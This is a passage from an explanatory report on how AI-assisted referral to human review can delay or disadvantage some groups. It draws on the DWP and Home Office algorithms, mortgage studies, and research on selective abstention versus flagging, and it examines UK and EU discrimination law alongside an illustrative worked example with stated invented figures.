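| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, although staff rejected a much smaller share of the older group's requests. DWP accepts that the model works less well than expected for some age groups and plans to retrain it.

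The figures for nationality are harder to judge. Reviews of non-UK nationals led to a rejection about as often as reviews of UK nationals, so moving reviews from one group to the other would probably not stop more fraud. But the same figures imply that non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to have a request reviewed and then approved, and so to wait unnecessarily. The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, says in its decision *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards are effective. However, a model can still refer one nationality more often by using other details that correlate with nationality.

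Even a one-day delay can matter, because people ask for an advance when they are short of money. The direct benefit is modest. DWP told a parliamentary committee that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests in three years after the model flagged them, which saved less than £5 million.

Couples wait much longer to marry when the UK government suspects a sham marriage, one entered into to get around immigration law. The Home Office's *Sham Marriage and Civil Partnerships* sets a notice period of 28 days before a wedding, which officials can extend to 70 days to investigate. Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity, found that an algorithm had been rating referred couples red (investigate) or green since at least April 2019. The algorithm rated couples that included Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian people red far more often than other couples.

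Officials extended the wait in 15,000 cases, according to records that openDemocracy obtained, which go back to before the algorithm was introduced. They found 1,319 sham marriages among all the couples referred. Even if all of these were among the extended cases, more than 90% of the couples who had to wait longer were not found to be in a sham marriage.

*Racial Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Wei and Zhao, 2022) studied how long US lenders took to process mortgage applications from 2001 to 2006. Rajan summarises the results in *Paper Spotlight*. Black applicants waited 1.8 days longer than white applicants, and 3.4 days longer than white applicants to the same lender. For loans sold to government-sponsored mortgage companies, the gap was as large as 7.2 days. For loans sold to private investors, which often required few documents, applications from Black borrowers were processed almost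 a day faster than those from white borrowers.

These applicants were not in a queue that an AI system had created, so the study shows only that waits in lending can differ by race. More recent research suggests that automation may help some applicants. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same loan officer. The gap in access was smaller where lenders used automated underwriting, although the gap in cost was slightly larger. But *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports that minority applicants are less likely to get an automated approval, and that differences in measurable risk explain most of the gap in refusals.

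### Hiding the prediction or adding a warning

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling uncertain predictions when an official decides every case with help from a model. Under selective abstention, the official doesn't see predictions that are too uncertain and decides those cases alone. Under selective friction, the official sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

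They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives one of two outcomes a probability p, the entropy is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a prediction is 1 when the predicted probability is 50% and 0 when the model is certain. If the threshold were 0.9, the system would hide or flag every prediction with a probability between about 32% and 68%. Sargeant and colleagues assume that the model's probabilities are calibrated overall but not within each group.

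Their first case is consumer credit. Past discrimination has left some groups with thin or patchy credit records, so the model's predictions for them are more often uncertain. When the model abstains on uncertain cases, these applicants go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Two people who are equally likely to repay could face different procedures because the model had less data on one of them.

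Friction keeps both applicants in the same procedure, but it has risks. The lender may ignore the flag and accept a biased refusal. Or, when the model rates an applicant as low risk but with some doubt, the lender may treat the flag as a reason to refuse. Sargeant and colleagues find the second risk the most troubling, because prejudice could influence who gets refused. They cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. That evidence comes from a study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, although Sargeant and colleagues describe it as evidence about lenders.

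In the second case, a judge sees a prediction of whether an offender will commit another crime. Predictions may be less certain for women and ethnic minorities, so under abstention the judge would sentence more of them without the model. That could help or harm them, depending on how well the judge decides alone. Friction resembles the approach the Wisconsin Supreme Court took in 2016, when it let judges use a risk score called COMPAS if it came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that those warnings make judges much more sceptical, because judges tend to shift their own estimates towards a score they have seen.

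They prefer friction on legal grounds but say they don't know whether it leads to better decisions. They think it could help if the flags are accurate and not too frequent, and if officials have the training and time to act on them. They call for research on whether officials override flagged predictions more often for some groups than for others.

Experiments on accuracy have had mixed results. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with breathing failure, which has three common causes. The clinicians first handled three cases without AI. In later cases, some saw all of a model's predictions, while others saw the wrong predictions replaced by a message that the model was deferring to them. The table covers decisions where the model was wrong,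 plus a few where the system also hid a correct prediction.

| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model was deferring | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the rise in unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. They may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. A person who takes over a case from an AI system may therefore decide differently from one who has never used it. The rate of missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 points among the rest.

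In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, using 80 photographs that a model had deferred to humans because its confidence was low. People were most accurate, at 61.9%, when they were told only that the model had deferred. Accuracy was 58.4% with no information about the model, about 59% with both the deferral notice and the model's prediction, and about 56% with the prediction alone. The researchers had picked photographs on which the model was right exactly half the time, so its predictions were no better than chance. The uncertain predictions of a lender's model might be more informative.

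Neither experiment compared results for different groups of patients or applicants. Friction also requires a person to look at every case, so it doesn't help an organisation that can review only one in ten.

### Discrimination law

Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold can break the UK's Equality Act 2010 even if it is the same for everyone. Under section 19, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it. The threshold is a neutral rule, and in their view being moved to a slower and less consistent procedure is a disadvantage, even for someone who eventually gets the right decision.

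The organisation can defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as preventing wrong decisions. It would have to show that abstention prevents them and that no less discriminatory method would achieve the same aim. Sargeant and colleagues name three possible alternatives: recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, and friction. They consider friction easier to defend because it keeps everyone in one procedure and doesn't discard the prediction. Friction could still be unlawful if flags led officials to refuse more people from a protected group. Their argument concerns hypothetical systems, and a court might not accept that a short wait is enough of a disadvantage.

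Setting different thresholds for different groups carries a legal risk. Under section 13 of the Act, treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, and with few exceptions, such as age, an organisation can't justify it. Who can complain depends on whether review is a benefit or a burden. If a bank sends more applicants from one ethnic group to a slow manual check, those applicants have a case. If the check mainly corrects wrongful refusals, applicants from other groups might have one. Section 158 allows proportionate measures to help a group overcome a disadvantage, which might cover some thresholds that give a group more of these corrective checks.

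Extra scrutiny can itself be unlawful. In 2001, British immigration officers at Prague airport questioned Roma passengers more intensively than others. The Institute of Race Relations reports that the officers refused entry to almost 90% of Roma passengers and 0.2% of others. In *Regina v. Immigration Officer at Prague Airport and another* (2004), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the checks discriminated on racial grounds (Radio Prague, *British Law Lords rule British immigration checks at Ruzyne were discriminatory*).

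Nationality falls under race in section 9 of the Act, although DWP states in its assessment that it isn't a protected characteristic. Immigration control has special rules, and in its marriage guidance the Home Office (2015) refers to a ministerial authorisation for using nationality in risk profiles. However, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reported that the Home Office had itself raised the possibility of indirect discrimination in its equality assessment of the marriage algorithm, and Public Law Project has since begun legal action on that ground.

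EU law makes a similar distinction. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, an organisation can justify a neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group, but generally can't justify treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin. But data protection law treats human review as a protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person unless an exception applies. Under an act passed in 2025, the UK allows most such decisions if people can ask for a human to step in.

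### Three ways to weigh errors and delays

Suppose every review in the running example delays someone. We measure the harm of a delay relative to the harm of one uncorrected error, so at 0.1, ten delays are as bad as one error. The table uses the version of the example with confidence scores, in which reviewers fix every error they see. The "same rate" plan reviews the 10% of each group's outputs with the lowest confidence scores. Each pair of figures gives the harm to group A, then to group B. All the figures are invented.

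| Plan | Reviews of A and B | Harm if a delay counts as 0 | Harm if it counts as 0.1 | Harm if it counts as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 and 0 | 360 and 200 | 360 and 200 | 360 and 200 |
| Least confident first | 600 and 400 | 120 and 40 | 180 and 80 | 420 and 240 |
| Equal error | 360 and 640 | 216 and 24 | 252 and 88 | 396 and 344 |
| Same rate | 900 and 100 | 116 and 160 | 206 and 170 | 566 and 210 |

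The best plan depends on how much weight each person's harm gets. One view is that an error or a delay matters equally whoever suffers it, so the organisation should choose the plan with the lowest total harm. A second view gives extra weight to people who are already worse off, because a mistake or a week without money hurts them most. A third is that nobody should face more checks because of their group, so both groups should have the same chance of review. The next table ranks the plans from best to worst on each view. For the second view, harm to B counts eight times as much as harm to A. For the third, the plan with the smallest difference in review rates comes first, and total harm breaks ties.

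| View | Delay counts as 0 | Delay counts as 0.1 | Delay counts as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm counts equally | Least confident, equal error, same rate, none | Least confident, equal error, same rate, none | None, least confident, equal error, same rate |
| Extra weight for B | Equal error, least confident, same rate, none | Least confident, equal error, same rate, none | None, same rate, least confident, equal error |
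| Same chance of review | Same rate, none, least confident, equal error | Same rate, none, least confident, equal error | None, same rate, least confident, equal error |

Counting the harm from delay changes the second view most. If delay does no harm, equalising the error rates ranks first when harm to B counts more than six times as much as harm to A. If harm to B counts eight times as much, equalising loses first place once a delay does about 2% as much harm as an error. Above 6.7%, someone who cares most about B should want fewer reviews of B, because equalising is then worse for B than reviewing the least confident outputs. Most of the extra reviews delay people in B whose outputs were right.

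Each view has a drawback. Counting all harm equally means reviewing 40% of B's outputs and under 7% of A's, so people in B wait far more often. Giving extra weight to harm in B means more errors in A, where some people may be poorer than many in B. Giving both groups the same chance of review leaves 16% of B's outputs wrong, compared with 4% if reviewers check the outputs the system is least confident about. Supporters of a single confidence threshold can also claim to treat everyone equally, since the same score leads to the same procedure regardless of group. The law on indirect discrimination exists because a rule applied equally to everyone can still put one group at a disadvantage.

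The organisation can also make the delay less harmful. Do Nascimento proposes that when an AI system refers an important case to a person, nobody should lose a benefit or miss a deadline while the case is waiting. This is fairly easy for a benefit already being paid, because the payments can continue until someone has looked at the case. But the organisation would have to pay new claims before checking them, and money paid to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.
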